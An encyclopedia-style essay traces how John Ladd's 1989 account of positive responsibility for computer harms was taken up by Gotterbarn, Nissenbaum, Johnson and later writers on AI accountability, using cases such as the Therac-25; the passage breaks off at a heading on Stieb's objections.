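# The reception of John Ladd's work on computers and moral responsibility

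## What Ladd argued in 1989 and where his essay was reprinted

John Ladd (born 1917) was a moral philosopher at Brown University who wrote about computing late in his career. In his 1989 computer ethics essay "Computers and Moral Responsibility: A Framework for an Ethical Analysis," he examined what it means to be responsible when a computer system harms someone. People ordinarily look for a person to blame, but with computers they often can't find one, because many people built the system, nobody intended the harm, and the machine itself seems to have caused it. Ladd thought part of the problem was the notion of responsibility people bring to such cases. He proposed another, in which being responsible means having regard for how one's actions affect others. At least one writer on software engineering took up the idea by name, but how widely it spread beyond that is less clear.

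Ladd came to Brown in 1950, according to the Encyclopedia Brunoniana, and the university's history of its philosophy department lists him among those who renewed it after the Second World War. His earlier work, such as his analysis of Navaho ethics in *The structure of a moral code* (Ladd, 1957), did not concern machines. He was in his early seventies when Gould published his computing essay in *The Information Web* (Gould, 1989, pp. 207–227), as one of thirteen chapters on the ethics of computer networks. Most of the other chapters deal with privacy, consent, voting or scientific work over networks, so the book was not an obvious place to look for a theory of responsibility.

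Later readers have encountered Ladd's argument largely through writers who quote it, and his claims are given here as those writers report them. The fullest account, with page numbers, is the earlier of two Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entries titled *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Ladd's distinction between kinds of responsibility comes mainly through the computer scientist Donald Gotterbarn, who applied it to software developers in *Informatics and Professional Responsibility* (2001).

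### From new conduct to new categories

Ladd opens by claiming that high technology, and computer technology in particular, raises new kinds of ethical problems that require "considerable restructuring of our traditional ethical categories". In these opening lines, which PhilArchive (an online archive of philosophy) reproduces, he denies that the philosopher's job is simply to apply ready-made categories to new situations. His reason is that computing has created new kinds of conduct and institutions, with "new vices and new virtues", and has given people new ways to help and abuse each other.

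But new conduct does not by itself call for new categories. Breaking into someone's computer account was once new, yet one might still judge it as a form of trespass. Weckert (2007) takes roughly this view in introducing the essays collected in *Computer Ethics*. Weckert thinks hacking is in some ways like breaking into a house, though with interesting differences, and that computers raise old questions in new ways without creating new kinds of problems. If Weckert is right, Ladd's opening premise is too strong.

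Ladd has a better case when he turns to one inherited category, responsibility, and the particular ways it goes wrong when computers are involved. This argument does not depend on computers being unprecedented. According to the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, many of the same concerns apply to other technologies, and a drug or a dam also has many makers who are far from the people it hurts. Computers differ, according to that entry, because blaming one is "just plausible enough to tempt us", whereas nobody thinks of blaming a gun.

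Ladd also attacks the belief that technology is an ethically neutral tool whose moral character depends entirely on the person using it. He traces this belief partly to what he calls the transparency of computer systems, meaning that people stop noticing the systems and so stop asking how they affect what people do. In practice, the line between a person's ends and means gets blurred. People who assume neutrality overlook the decisions to use a computer at all and to use a particular one. On Ladd's view, whoever made those decisions bears some responsibility, even if every later step followed the manual.

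### Negative, positive and task responsibility

Ladd calls the inherited notion negative responsibility, meaning blame or liability after a harm, with attention to what excuses a person from it. Gotterbarn distinguishes exemption from blame, which is a moral excuse, from exemption from liability, which is a legal one. A developer who thinks in these terms will respond to a failure by looking for a fact that clears them, such as a client's poor specification or somebody else's faulty module.

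Positive responsibility is the duty to have regard for how one's actions affect others. It applies before anything has gone wrong and still applies afterwards, since one can look back and ask what people ought to have done. The two main reports of Ladd describe it a little differently. Gotterbarn describes a virtue, or an obligation, of having regard for consequences to other people. In the earlier encyclopedia entry, a positive account of responsibility is about identifying and fulfilling duties that come from roles or relationships. Gotterbarn's version reaches further, because a programmer can have regard for a stranger whom the program will affect ten years later, even without having a role or relationship, in any ordinary sense, toward that stranger. Ladd's remark that responsibility may be remote fits this wider reading better.

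Task responsibility is responsibility limited to one narrowly defined job, so that anything outside it is "not my job". Gotterbarn gives the example of an interface designer who lays out data-entry screens without seeing the paper forms that the clerks will be typing from. The screens contain every required field, but in an order that makes them miserable to use. Under task responsibility, the designer is not responsible for this, because getting the forms was someone else's job. Gotterbarn treats this as a corollary of spreading blame among many people, since if the work is divided into small enough tasks, the harm falls outside all of them.

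On Ladd's account, positive responsibility differs from negative responsibility in that finding one person responsible leaves open whether others are responsible too. Legal compensation encourages the opposite view, since the matter looks closed once somebody has paid for the damage. But positive responsibility involves having regard for others, and one person's regard does not excuse anyone else from it. If a manager cancels the testing of a program and the programmer, knowing this, ships it anyway, both have failed, and the manager's failure does not lessen the programmer's. Gotterbarn counts it among the notion's virtues that several people can be responsible to different degrees.

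Ladd also holds that responsibility need not be "direct and proximate" and is more commonly "indirect and remote". On this view, people can't use the standard excuse that they were too far back in the chain of events. But if remoteness never excuses anyone, it is hard to see where the duty stops, since almost everyone who contributed to a computer system is remotely connected to almost everything it does. Ladd's quoted remarks do not resolve this difficulty.

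### Someone is responsible, and it is not the computer

Ladd recommends assuming that someone is responsible for a computer failure, "no matter how difficult it may be to determine" who. This is best read as a rule for conducting inquiries. An investigator who starts from the possibility that nobody was responsible can stop as soon as the evidence gets complicated, which happens quickly with large systems. The assumption would be much harder to defend as a claim about every case, since some failures may be nobody's fault.

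The presumption does not justify vague collective guilt either. According to the earlier encyclopedia entry, Ladd warned that talk of collective responsibility can hinder improvements to both practice and technology if nobody also investigates what went wrong. For example, a team that says "we all failed" may feel more responsible without learning which test it skipped.

Ladd calls it "a bit of an anthropomorphic nonsense" to ascribe moral responsibility to systems, whether technological ones such as computers or social ones. This seems to rule out blaming "the company" or "the process" as firmly as blaming the machine, and it leaves individual people responsible. William Bechtel had taken a different view of computers in 1985, arguing that a computer could be responsible for its own decisions, while the humans who built it would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take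 responsibility". The earlier entry uses Ladd's remark as an example of what many authors "simply assume", which seems fair, at least for the remark as quoted.

Ladd also explains why the mistake is tempting. A computer often takes over a task from a person who was answerable for the outcome, and the answerability seems to move along with the task, as if we had "'delegated' or 'abdicated' our decision-making powers to computers". Ladd calls this an illusion. Some people decided to have a machine produce the outcome, and they are responsible for that decision, though the phrase "the computer decided" doesn't mention them. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, writing on system design in 1992, thought the illusion strongest where a system both makes decisions and carries them out with no human oversight, and where it has a reputation as an expert.

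Ladd accepted that computers could properly be in charge of some things, because he thought computer control was similar enough to human control. He thought computers do better where the work needs fast, accurate processing over long unbroken periods, and humans do better where surprises and accidents are likely and "judgment" is required. That comparison described the machines of the 1980s and is now dated, but his conclusion about safety does not depend on it. He held that where a computer error might be disastrous, humans must keep the ability to step in and take back control, whether or not the task requires judgment.

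Two other philosophers held positions close to Ladd's but not the same. In 1979, James Moor wanted people to settle case by case, on evidence, whether a computer should decide something, and would have barred computers only from deciding our basic goals and values. In 1999, Arthur Kuflik distinguished the power to override a computer in each case from the power to review its performance periodically. Ladd seems to demand the power to override. Periodic review might be wiser where the machine is usually right and the human who intervenes is usually wrong, but it comes too late for anyone harmed between reviews.

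### Beside Hart's four senses

The earlier encyclopedia entry relates discussions of computing to a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four meanings of "responsible". Role-responsibility is having or carrying out the duties of a social role, as a ship's captain is responsible for the ship. Causal-responsibility is having caused something. Liability-responsibility is responsibility for causing harm in violation of the law. Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand and reason about what the relevant norms require, and to control one's conduct accordingly.

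Liability typically requires fault, and the entry uses the analysis of fault by Joel Feinberg, who also appears in Brown's list of its post-war philosophers. Feinberg set three conditions. The act must have caused the harm. It must have been faulty, meaning it made harm inappropriately likely, whether intentionally or through negligence. And the harm must be of the sort that the fault made likely. If an engineer fails to test the dosage software of a radiation machine and a patient then trips over the power cable, the third condition is not met.

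Ladd's terms only partly match Hart's. Negative responsibility is close to liability-responsibility, but it covers moral blame as well as law. Positive responsibility is nearest to role-responsibility, and on the narrower of the two readings above it may be little more than that. On the wider reading it extends beyond any role, since people owe some regard to others whatever their job. Task responsibility looks like role-responsibility with the role defined as narrowly as possible. The later argument over machines is mostly about capacity-responsibility. Friedman and Kahn, for instance, denied that computers could be moral agents because they lack intentionality, meaning roughly that their internal states are not really about anything. Ladd adds least to Hart on causation, where he loosens the required connection but does not say, in the passages that others quote, how loose it can be.

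### The anthologies

Teachers of computer ethics in the 1980s and 1990s relied heavily on collections of readings, and one of these included Ladd before he wrote the 1989 essay. Deborah Johnson and John Snapper's *Ethical Issues in the Use of Computers* (1985) contains his "The Quest for a Code of Professional Ethics: An Intellectual and Moral Confusion". According to Joho the Blog's *Computer Ethics 1985*, a recollection by a former philosophy professor who taught from the book, the opening part has eight pieces on codes of conduct. Six simply present the codes of various computing associations, and Ladd's is one of the other two. This essay is separate from the one on responsibility, and a citation of one is no evidence that anyone read the other. But the two are related. Gotterbarn, who took positive responsibility from Ladd, ended by commending a new code of ethics for software engineers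 as an attempt to define it, which is odd because Ladd had called the quest for such a code a confusion.

Ladd's 1989 essay was soon reprinted. Mitcham's (1995) annotated bibliography lists it in Charles Dunlop and Rob Kling's *Computerization and Controversy* (1991), a reader of more than 750 pages. It comes right after the editors' introduction in the part on ethical perspectives and professional responsibilities, ahead of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of conduct. This was a far better place to find Ladd's essay than Gould's book about networks. Gotterbarn cites Gould's volume for Ladd, with the date 1988, but he also cites Dunlop and Kling's for two of the excuses that developers make, so he could have read the essay in either.

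It is unclear whether Ladd appears in Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum's *Computers, Ethics, and Social Values* (1995), which effectively replaced the 1985 collection. Mitcham announces it as forthcoming, with 67 articles on seven topics. Either of Ladd's essays would fit under one of them, "liability, professional responsibility, and codes", but the notice doesn't list individual articles.

By 2007 at least one major selection left Ladd out. Weckert's *Computer Ethics* reprints 39 essays and has a part on responsibility and professionalism. It includes Gotterbarn's 2001 article and Nissenbaum's 1994 article on accountability, known for its four barriers to holding anyone to account for computer failures, but nothing by Ladd. The omission may not reflect Weckert's opinion of Ladd's essay, even though the series editors describe each volume as its editor's choice of "the most seminal essays of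 enduring interest". All 39 essays first appeared in journals or magazines, whereas Ladd's was a book chapter. If Weckert chose only from journals and magazines, he would have left it out however highly he thought of it.

### Two encyclopedia entries

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* has had two entries called "Computing and Moral Responsibility", and Ladd's place in them is very different. The earlier one was in the encyclopedia's archive by spring 2005 and stayed in editions up to 2011. It quotes six passages from the 1989 essay and refers to Ladd on nearly every topic: the positive notion of responsibility, shared and indirect responsibility, the presumption that someone is responsible, the illusion of delegation, the myth of neutrality, the responsibility of machines, and the need for human override. Only a few other authors get as much attention.

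Merel Noorman wrote the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023). It quotes Ladd once, on new modes of conduct, to support the point that social and legal conventions lag behind what a technology makes possible. Noorman's example is an Italian court's conviction of three Google executives over a video that users had uploaded. The entry mentions Ladd only once more, in a discussion of Gotterbarn, who, "[i]n reference to Ladd", distinguishes negative from positive responsibility. Noorman attributes the argument against ethical neutrality to Gotterbarn. When she says that having many contributors does not abolish responsibility, she cites Nissenbaum, Gotterbarn and several later writers, but not Ladd.

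This is decent evidence that by 2012 a reader was more likely to encounter positive responsibility as Gotterbarn's idea, with an acknowledgement to Ladd, than as Ladd's own. It is only weak evidence that philosophers had come to think less of the argument, because Noorman organised her entry differently, around the conditions for holding a person responsible and the question of whether machines can be moral agents, and had a lot of newer literature to cover. The earlier entry may also overstate Ladd's prominence, since it drew on a smaller field. PhilArchive records a modest 12 citations of the essay, against 4 for Snapper's 1985 article on responsibility for computer errors, but this count omits readers who took the idea from Gotterbarn and cited only him.

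## Accountability in Nissenbaum and Johnson, compared with Ladd

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton University, took up Ladd's question five years after he published his essay. In *Computing and Accountability* (1994), she asked why nobody seems to answer for the harm that computer systems do. She argued that four features of computing, which she called barriers to accountability, hide the people who ought to answer. She returned to these barriers in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). Both papers list Ladd's essay in their references, but she uses it less than one might expect, and her method depends on blame, the idea he wanted to get away from.

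Nissenbaum's aim is closer to Ladd's. She wants accountability mainly to prevent harm, because she thinks people who will have to answer for a harm are the most motivated to prevent it. The harms she has in mind include small losses of time and convenience as well as deaths.

### Feinberg's conditions and the four barriers

Nissenbaum starts from a strict notion of responsibility for harm, which requires that a person both caused the harm and intended it. Someone who deliberately installs a virus on her employer's computer meets both conditions. But people also blame others for harm they did not intend. Few people were willing to excuse Robert Morris, whose internet worm did widespread damage because of a bug he had not intended. Nissenbaum therefore follows Joel Feinberg and replaces intention with fault, which also covers negligence and recklessness. A person who fails to take precautions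 that any reasonable person would have taken is at fault. She also loosens the causal condition, so that an action need only be one significant factor among several. She leaves out Feinberg's further requirement that the harm be of the sort the fault made likely.

The problem of many hands arises because the person who causes a harm is often not the person at fault for it. A political leader may take a disastrous step on the word of a trusted adviser. In a software company, a board votes, managers interpret the decision, and programmers carry it out, perhaps with code from an older system that nobody now fully understands. No one person in either case is clearly both a cause of the harm and at fault for it. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of how law might treat AI systems that act on their own, Nissenbaum adapted the term from Dennis Thompson, who had applied it to public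 officials.

Bugs undermine the fault condition, because if every large program contains errors whatever anyone does, an error is not evidence of carelessness. Nissenbaum compares two engineering disasters. The Tacoma Narrows bridge collapsed although its builders had followed the best specifications of the day, and analysts tend to agree that nobody was to blame. NASA launched the Challenger space shuttle despite known limitations in its O-rings, and critics call that reckless. People who regard bugs as inevitable will tend to see every software failure as blameless, like the Tacoma Narrows collapse, and so miss cases where someone may have been reckless, as with Challenger.

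When people blame the computer, the machine seems to meet both conditions by itself. It is usually the nearest cause of the harm, and people credit it with thoughts and intentions because it does work that humans used to answer for, such as approving loans or estimating a patient's chance of survival. They then stop looking before they reach a human. Nissenbaum thinks we should not have to settle whether computers really decide or think before settling who is accountable. Her position is more careful than Ladd's dismissal of machine responsibility as nonsense, and it leads to the same practical conclusion.

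Ownership without liability differs from the other barriers, which make it hard to see who was at fault. Both conditions can still be met, but a software company that has clearly caused harm through negligence may owe nothing because its licence disclaims all damages. Nissenbaum quotes licences that restrict what the customer may do with a program but provide it "as is", with the customer bearing the entire risk. The owner of an escaped Doberman could not disclaim liability in this way.

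### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built to treat cancer. Between 1985 and 1987 it massively overdosed six patients. Three died, and the other three suffered irreversible injuries, two of them very serious. Earlier models had hardware interlocks as a safeguard, but AECL left the Therac-25's safety largely to software. It reused code from the earlier models, assuming the code was safe because it had never hurt anyone. The code had been faulty all along, but the interlocks had kept the faults from surfacing.

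Nissenbaum takes her facts mainly from a 1993 investigation by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner. They found at least two significant coding errors, a faulty microswitch, obscure error messages, inadequate testing, and a safety analysis that exaggerated the machine's reliability. The hospitals were also negligent in at least two cases. In one, the monitors for watching the patient were not working, and in another, the clinic kept poor treatment records.

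Nissenbaum uses the case to illustrate the problem of many hands. Nine groups had a significant causal connection to the machine, from AECL's programmers and executives to the hospitals' physicists and technicians. The technicians were nearest to the harm because they entered the doses and pressed the buttons, but that alone did not put them at fault. There is better evidence of fault in the software engineering, the testing and the company's slow response.

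The other barriers fit the case less neatly. Someone might excuse the two coding errors as normal for any program, but that would not excuse the poor testing or the missing interlocks. Blaming the computer was hardly the problem at first. One technician reportedly answered a patient's cries by denying that a burn was possible, which suggests too much faith in the machine. As for liability, a patient sued the hospital, the manufacturer and the service organization in 1985, and the parties settled out of court without anyone having to explain in public what had gone wrong. AECL made no special effort to tell other clinics about the overdoses.

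Leveson and Turner called the overdoses "accidents" and said they did not wish to criticize the manufacturer or anyone else. Nissenbaum objects that their findings are an excellent starting place for such criticism. If investigators regularly decline to ask who was to blame in complicated cases, she argues, people will come to accept that some harms are no one's doing.

### Accountability without liability

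Her first remedy is to keep accountability separate from liability. Liability starts from the victim's loss, so several parties can share the compensation, and once one of them has paid it all, the others owe the victim nothing. Accountability starts from what each person did, so if several people are to blame, each is fully accountable, however many others there are. Nissenbaum mentions a New York murder case in which the court treated three defendants as equally responsible for a killing, although it was almost certain which of them had pulled the trigger. She also discusses Ford's executives, who declined to improve the Pinto's design after weighing the cost against the value of lives and injuries. She thinks they would have decided differently if they had been thinking about accountability to society. This is plausible, but she is more certain of it than her evidence allows.

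Her second remedy is a standard of care for software, which would include simpler designs, independent audits, built-in redundancy and good documentation. With such a standard, an investigator could tell a bug caused by bad practice from one that occurred despite good practice, and an engineer in a large company could cite it to a manager who wanted to rush the work.

Third, she recommends strict liability for defective consumer software and for software with a great impact on society. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm even if it was not at fault, as a dairy pays when its spoiled milk makes someone ill. Victims would then get compensation while others argue about blame.

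The third remedy is slightly at odds with the first. Nissenbaum writes that strict liability would shift the "burden-of-accountability" to producers, which conflates liability with accountability just after she has separated them. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, reads her as holding that responsibility for a wrong is sufficient but not necessary for accountability, since one can be accountable for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine has done. This reading fits her remark that someone should be accountable even for bugs that persist despite good practice, but it fits less well with her claim that accountability, unlike liability, depends on cause and fault. She seems to use "accountability" in both a narrow and a broad sense, without always making clear which she means.

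### What Nissenbaum takes from Ladd

Nissenbaum's 1994 article cites Ladd's essay only twice, each time alongside other works. The first citation, with Feinberg, Thompson and two others, supports the point that the problem of many hands, which she also calls the problem of collective responsibility, is not unique to computing. The second, with James Moor and John Snapper, is for "other discussions and proposed solutions", where she warns that accountability is lost when a computer takes over a human function and nobody works out who will answer for it instead. The reference list of the 1996 paper appears to follow the order of citation and lists the same five works on collective responsibility consecutively, so that paper very probably cites Ladd for the first point too.

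Neither of Nissenbaum's citations of Ladd concerns positive responsibility, and she does not cite him on the two points where they agree most closely. Both tell investigators to presume that someone is responsible, although Nissenbaum makes an exception when careful investigation shows that the malfunction was nobody's fault. Both also hold that finding one person responsible does not clear the others. She knew his essay and may have taken these ideas from it, but they are not unusual enough to show that she did.

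The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Nissenbaum with a "general focus on positive responsibility". That phrase describes her aims better than her method. She says she does not want "an obsession with pinning the blame on someone", but she still determines who is accountable by asking who caused the harm and who was at fault. Ladd wanted a notion of responsibility that people could apply without first establishing fault.

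Nissenbaum's approach is better for deciding who should answer for the Therac-25 overdoses, because it gives an investigator a reason to look past the technicians and shows what to look for earlier in the chain of causes. On Ladd's account, all nine groups were probably responsible in some way, but his quoted remarks give no way to distinguish a technician's share from a safety engineer's. Nissenbaum's approach also has a gap. She writes that the developers would have been clearly accountable "had" the guidelines that Leveson and Turner discuss been known when the machine was built. This suggests that there was no settled standard for calling the developers negligent in the 1980s, although inadequate testing would presumably count as negligence by almost any standard.

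Ladd's notion is more useful for understanding the people who were not at fault. Fritz Hager, a physicist at the hospital in Tyler, Texas, set out on his own initiative to trace the source of the problem, months before the US Food and Drug Administration acted. Hager had done nothing wrong, so asking who was to blame does little to explain why his conduct mattered. He had regard for what the machine was doing to patients, which is more or less what Ladd meant by positive responsibility. AECL lacked the same regard when it failed to warn other clinics, but Nissenbaum can explain that failure as negligence, so Ladd's notion has only a slight advantage there.

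### Johnson on norms

If the fault condition needs a standard, someone has to supply it, and this was the main concern of Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology who read a draft of Nissenbaum's 1996 paper. In *Accountability and computer decision systems*, Johnson and Mulvey (1995) work through a hypothetical scenario, looking first at the part norms play in judgments of responsibility and then at what the people in each role owe one another. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, which collects predictions from the 1990s, quotes their conclusion that designers of such systems should spell out how they ought to behave. Johnson and Mulvey see this as part of becoming a profession and expect accountability to follow from it.

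The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats poorly articulated norms as a further barrier that underlies many of the others. Nobody can tell an innocent bug from a negligent one without programming standards, or assess fault among many hands without agreement on what each party must do. Users who don't know what to expect of a system will blame the computer when it disappoints them.

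Johnson and Mulvey propose a fiduciary model for designers and clients. It suits cases where one party seeks the other's expertise to make better decisions, as patients do with doctors. The two share decisions within a continuing relationship of trust. This would help a client who doesn't know what to ask for, but it would have done less for the patients the Therac-25 burned. AECL's clients were hospitals, and the patients had no relationship with the designers. A duty to the client protects patients only if the client looks after them, whereas Ladd's duty of regard applies to them directly.

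It is unclear whether Johnson and Mulvey cite Ladd, although Johnson had co-edited the 1985 collection that contains Ladd's essay on professional codes. Nissenbaum's 1994 article does cite a 1993 report by Johnson and Mulvey.

Johnson returned to the subject in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), where she objects that people who call for accountable algorithms mostly ask for transparent ones. She begins instead from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A forum can be a court or a group of customers organizing a boycott.

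Johnson changes one part of Bovens's account, on which both sides believe that the actor owes an explanation. This seems to imply that a president who denies owing one is not accountable. Johnson thinks this is wrong, so she treats accountability as a social practice that can be more or less developed. People help to create the obligation by demanding explanations, even when the first demands go unanswered. An actor who responds reinforces the norm, even if the response is evasive. Her example is Richard Nixon's remark about Watergate, "I am responsible but not to blame", with which he went through the ritual of accountability while deflecting blame for what he had done. Johnson doesn't connect this with Ladd, but it points to a risk in his proposal. If people can accept responsibility without blame, they can also do so to avoid blame they deserve.

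Johnson's example of a developed accountability practice is the inquiry after a bridge collapse. Investigators may find that a beam failed, and then ask whether the manufacturer made it badly, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the contractors installed it wrongly, or somebody let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question has its own norms and people responsible for answering it. Algorithms mostly lack such norms. Designers have informal habits for choosing data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, but Johnson finds these too poorly articulated for the public to hold anyone to them. The algorithms cannot be accountable in the designers' place, because they have no beliefs or obligations and cannot face consequences.

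This article cites neither Ladd's essay nor Nissenbaum's papers on accountability. Johnson remarks, without a reference, that algorithmic decision-making "generally involves many hands", so the phrase had perhaps come into common use by then.

### The barriers applied to machine learning

Nissenbaum co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which appeared within days of Johnson's article. It applies her barriers to machine learning, in which a system gets its behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. It also combines Feinberg's analysis of blame with Bovens's actors and forums. On this account, the accountable actors will almost always include people whose faulty actions caused harm, and the forum will almost always include the people harmed.

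The problem of many hands gets worse with machine learning. Different people may define the task, collect the data, train the model, evaluate it and monitor it in use. They often start from a model that another company has trained, which many people also worked on. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a technical challenge that people can meet.

Bugs change more, because a machine-learning system produces some wrong answers even when everyone has done their job, whereas in 1994 a bug was a mistake. Suppose developers promise that a skin-cancer detector will be right 94 percent of the time, and it is. They can describe each missed cancer as an expected error. They can also blame the system as a whole, by treating the 6 percent as a fact about the model when people chose to accept it. Cooper and colleagues point out that when somebody rejects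 one of these excuses, a developer can switch to the other. On ownership, they add that companies use trade secrets to keep auditors out, and that manufacturers may blame the human user, as has happened after crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

They keep strict liability and standards of care as remedies, and add audits at each stage of development. In 1994 Nissenbaum had recommended careful attention to each case as the best hope for the present, but they no longer think this is enough. They want permanent institutions with the power to call people to account. They take some encouragement from research on algorithmic fairness, where computer scientists set out to correct discrimination when they could have dismissed it as a bug.

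Their bibliography still includes Feinberg, but not Ladd. The only documented link from Ladd to this literature was never strong, and it therefore ends with Nissenbaum's earlier papers.

Writers in 2025 and 2026 still use the barriers and, when introducing them, credit Nissenbaum, often along with Cooper and colleagues. *Follow the Norm* (2026) restates them for current AI and traces bugs to probabilistic outputs and biased training data. *Governing AI Agents* applies them to liability. It argues that if culpability were the main test, an AI agent's designers and operators could absolve themselves by pointing to its autonomy, and operators could even escape liability by failing to control it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents that may have no human operator and warns that responsibility could become too diffuse to matter.

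*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes the more original point that a trained model's refusal of a request depends jointly on its data, the rankings people gave its answers and its written principles, so that the many hands are "folded into a single artifact". In most institutions one person can catch another's mistake, but a skewed guideline for ranking answers affects every copy of the model unless a later check catches it. The Therac-25 was different because investigators could at least separate a faulty switch from a faulty line of code.

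*No One to Blame* (2026) makes the most direct criticism, that researchers have studied the barriers in isolation and so missed how they compound. This is fair to Nissenbaum's early papers, which take the barriers one at a time, but less fair to Cooper and colleagues, who call them interdependent and describe the switching between excuses. The other, deeper objection is that talk of barriers implies accountability would work if someone removed them, whereas the conditions under which companies build and deploy AI may make it unachievable. If so, investigators who follow the presumption that Ladd and Nissenbaum share would be looking for someone they cannot find. But neither of them claimed that the search would be easy, and Leveson and Turner found many faulty practices even though they called the events accidents. Showing that the search is pointless would take similarly thorough investigations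 of AI failures that found nobody to hold accountable.

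## Positive responsibility for software developers: Gotterbarn's case and Stieb's objections

Nissenbaum wrote mainly for people who have to work out who should answer for a harm after it happens, whereas Gotterbarn (2001) wanted to change how developers understand their job before they ship anything. He turned Ladd's distinction between negative and positive responsibility into a professional standard. This is the clearest case of Ladd's influence, and it led to the most direct attack on positive responsibility, by James Stieb of Drexel University.

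Gotterbarn begins with examples of software failures. In 1991 a major telephone outage in the United States followed a change to three lines of a signaling program that had millions of lines. Nobody tested the change, because it looked insignificant. In New Jersey, an inmate under house arrest took off his electronic anklet. One computer detected this and called another, but it got a busy signal and never called back, and the man committed murder while he was free. Gotterbarn thinks the programmers had too narrow an idea of what they were responsible for, not that they were bad people, and he traces this narrow idea to two errors.

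### Two errors about responsibility

One error is the belief that computing is ethically neutral. Ladd had also attacked this belief, but he attributed it to people's failure to notice the systems they use, whereas Gotterbarn blames how universities train programmers. Students practise on problems like finding the least common multiple of a set of numbers, and they come to treat every job as a crossword puzzle, where all that matters is solving it as given.

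Gotterbarn's best example is a real case in which a programmer wrote software to move a large X-ray device up and down a pole above a table. The software moved the device accurately to every position. After installation, a technician told a patient to get off the table and then lowered the device to table-top height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed them to death. Gotterbarn thinks that a programmer who had considered how people would use the machine might have required an extra confirmation before the device came down that far.

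He also describes a defense contractor whose shoulder-held missile launcher destroyed helicopters at a rate above the 97 percent specified. Because of a software error, it sometimes overheated and fatally burned the person holding it. The government withheld the final payment, and the company sued, arguing that it had met the specifications in full. The company's argument is a good example of an absurd excuse, but the case is a weaker example of the crossword-puzzle attitude, because the launcher contained an ordinary mistake, while the X-ray program did exactly what its author meant it to do.

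The other error is to model responsibility on malpractice, as a matter of legal blame and liability. People then look for whoever acted immediately before the harm, and once they have blamed that person, everyone else feels excused. The person they blame will point to other people's failures, until the blame is so widely spread that nobody has much of it. Gotterbarn calls this reasoning paradoxical because its premise is that several people failed to do what they should have done, and its conclusion is that none of them is responsible.

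### The inadequate interface

Gotterbarn's main example, which is much less dramatic, is the invented case of the interface designer who never saw the clerks' forms. NewLand's government has an accounting system so complicated that running it wastes a lot of taxpayers' money. Jim Midlevel, a local manager, knows where the waste is and designs changes that would remove much of it, although he doesn't understand the day-to-day procedures. His superiors hire the company of Fred Consultant, who has done good work for them before. Fred goes over the inputs and outputs with Jim and assigns the user interface to Joanne Buildscreen, one of his best engineers.

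The new system passes its acceptance test, and Jim is satisfied. But the clerks have to go back and forth between several screens to enter a single paper form. They complain, upper management returns to the old system, and NewLand gives Fred's company few further contracts.

People who think in terms of negative responsibility will first consider blaming Joanne, because her screens directly caused the complaints. But she has good excuses: the screens contained every field in the requirements, Jim accepted them, and getting the forms was not her job. She can add that Fred didn't adequately understand the task and that Jim should have involved the clerks. Both criticisms are correct, and on this model they help excuse her. A lawyer might not find even Joanne at fault, since a system that passed its acceptance test may not have breached any contract, even though taxpayers are still paying for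 the old system.

Under positive responsibility, the same facts count against all three. Joanne should have shown the clerks early versions of her screens. Jim should have coordinated the work with them. Fred should have met them to find out what they needed. Gotterbarn thinks Fred bears more of the responsibility because he knew how limited Jim's knowledge was. Fred also had less excuse than most because he had credited some of his earlier successes to good relations with users. Their responsibility continues after the failure. Fred has to prevent similar failures in future, and a professional in this position has to argue to upper management for bringing the new system back.

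Much of this doesn't require a new notion of responsibility. A consultant who never talks to the users is arguably negligent by ordinary standards, and someone using the malpractice model could say so. The duty to go back and argue for the system is different, because one could fairly blame Fred for the screens without giving him any further duty. Oddly, Gotterbarn finds no fault with upper management, who abandoned a cheaper system when somebody could presumably have rearranged the screens. If one person's responsibility does not exclude another's, upper management bears some responsibility too.

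### What Gotterbarn adds to Ladd

Gotterbarn claims that one can extend Ladd's notion so that nearly any ethical theory would justify it. He sorts theories by whether they rely on rules or consequences and whether they are individual or collective. A theory of individual rules can make regard for others a universal duty. A collective theory of consequences, such as Mill's, can require it to achieve the greatest good for the greatest number. His example for individual consequences is Adam Smith, whom he reads as holding that society benefits when individuals do good acts. For collective rules, he mentions only "the logic of the situation".

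The use of Smith is the least convincing part of this argument. Smith is better known for thinking that people often benefit society while pursuing their own interests, in which case a developer might do plenty of good without having regard for anyone else. Theories that do support positive responsibility can also disagree about what it requires. In NewLand, a follower of Mill might tell the clerks to put up with the screens if the taxpayers would save enough, while someone who believes in a duty to each user might not. Agreement that developers should have regard for others therefore settles less than Gotterbarn suggests.

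More importantly, Gotterbarn adds a further layer of duty for professionals, which he explicitly places beyond positive responsibility. A plumber must take "due care" that the pipes don't injure anyone, but does not have to advise customers on how a new system might affect their business or quality of life. Gotterbarn thinks a computing professional does have to give that sort of advice, and owes a "higher degree of care" to everyone the product affects, including a concern to "maximize the positive effects" for them. He also separates technical responsibility, which a mere technician can meet by following the good practices of the field, from responsibility based on values.

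Gotterbarn also wants developers to be clearer about whom they have obligations to. Joanne's employer was Fred, her client was Jim and her users were the clerks, and her obligations to them might conflict. He complains that most codes of ethics don't distinguish the three, but he credits some recent codes with giving developers ways to decide between conflicting obligations. His example is the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which two professional societies, the IEEE Computer Society and the ACM, had adopted in 1998.

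Finally, Gotterbarn predicts in his abstract that positive responsibility will reduce many problems in software development. In his last paragraph he goes further, saying "it is clear" that the disasters he began with would not have happened if practitioners had understood and adopted it. A more responsible team probably would have tested those three lines of code, but it is much less obvious that one would have foreseen the busy signal. Ladd makes no such promise in the passages that others quote.

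### Stieb's objections and the replies

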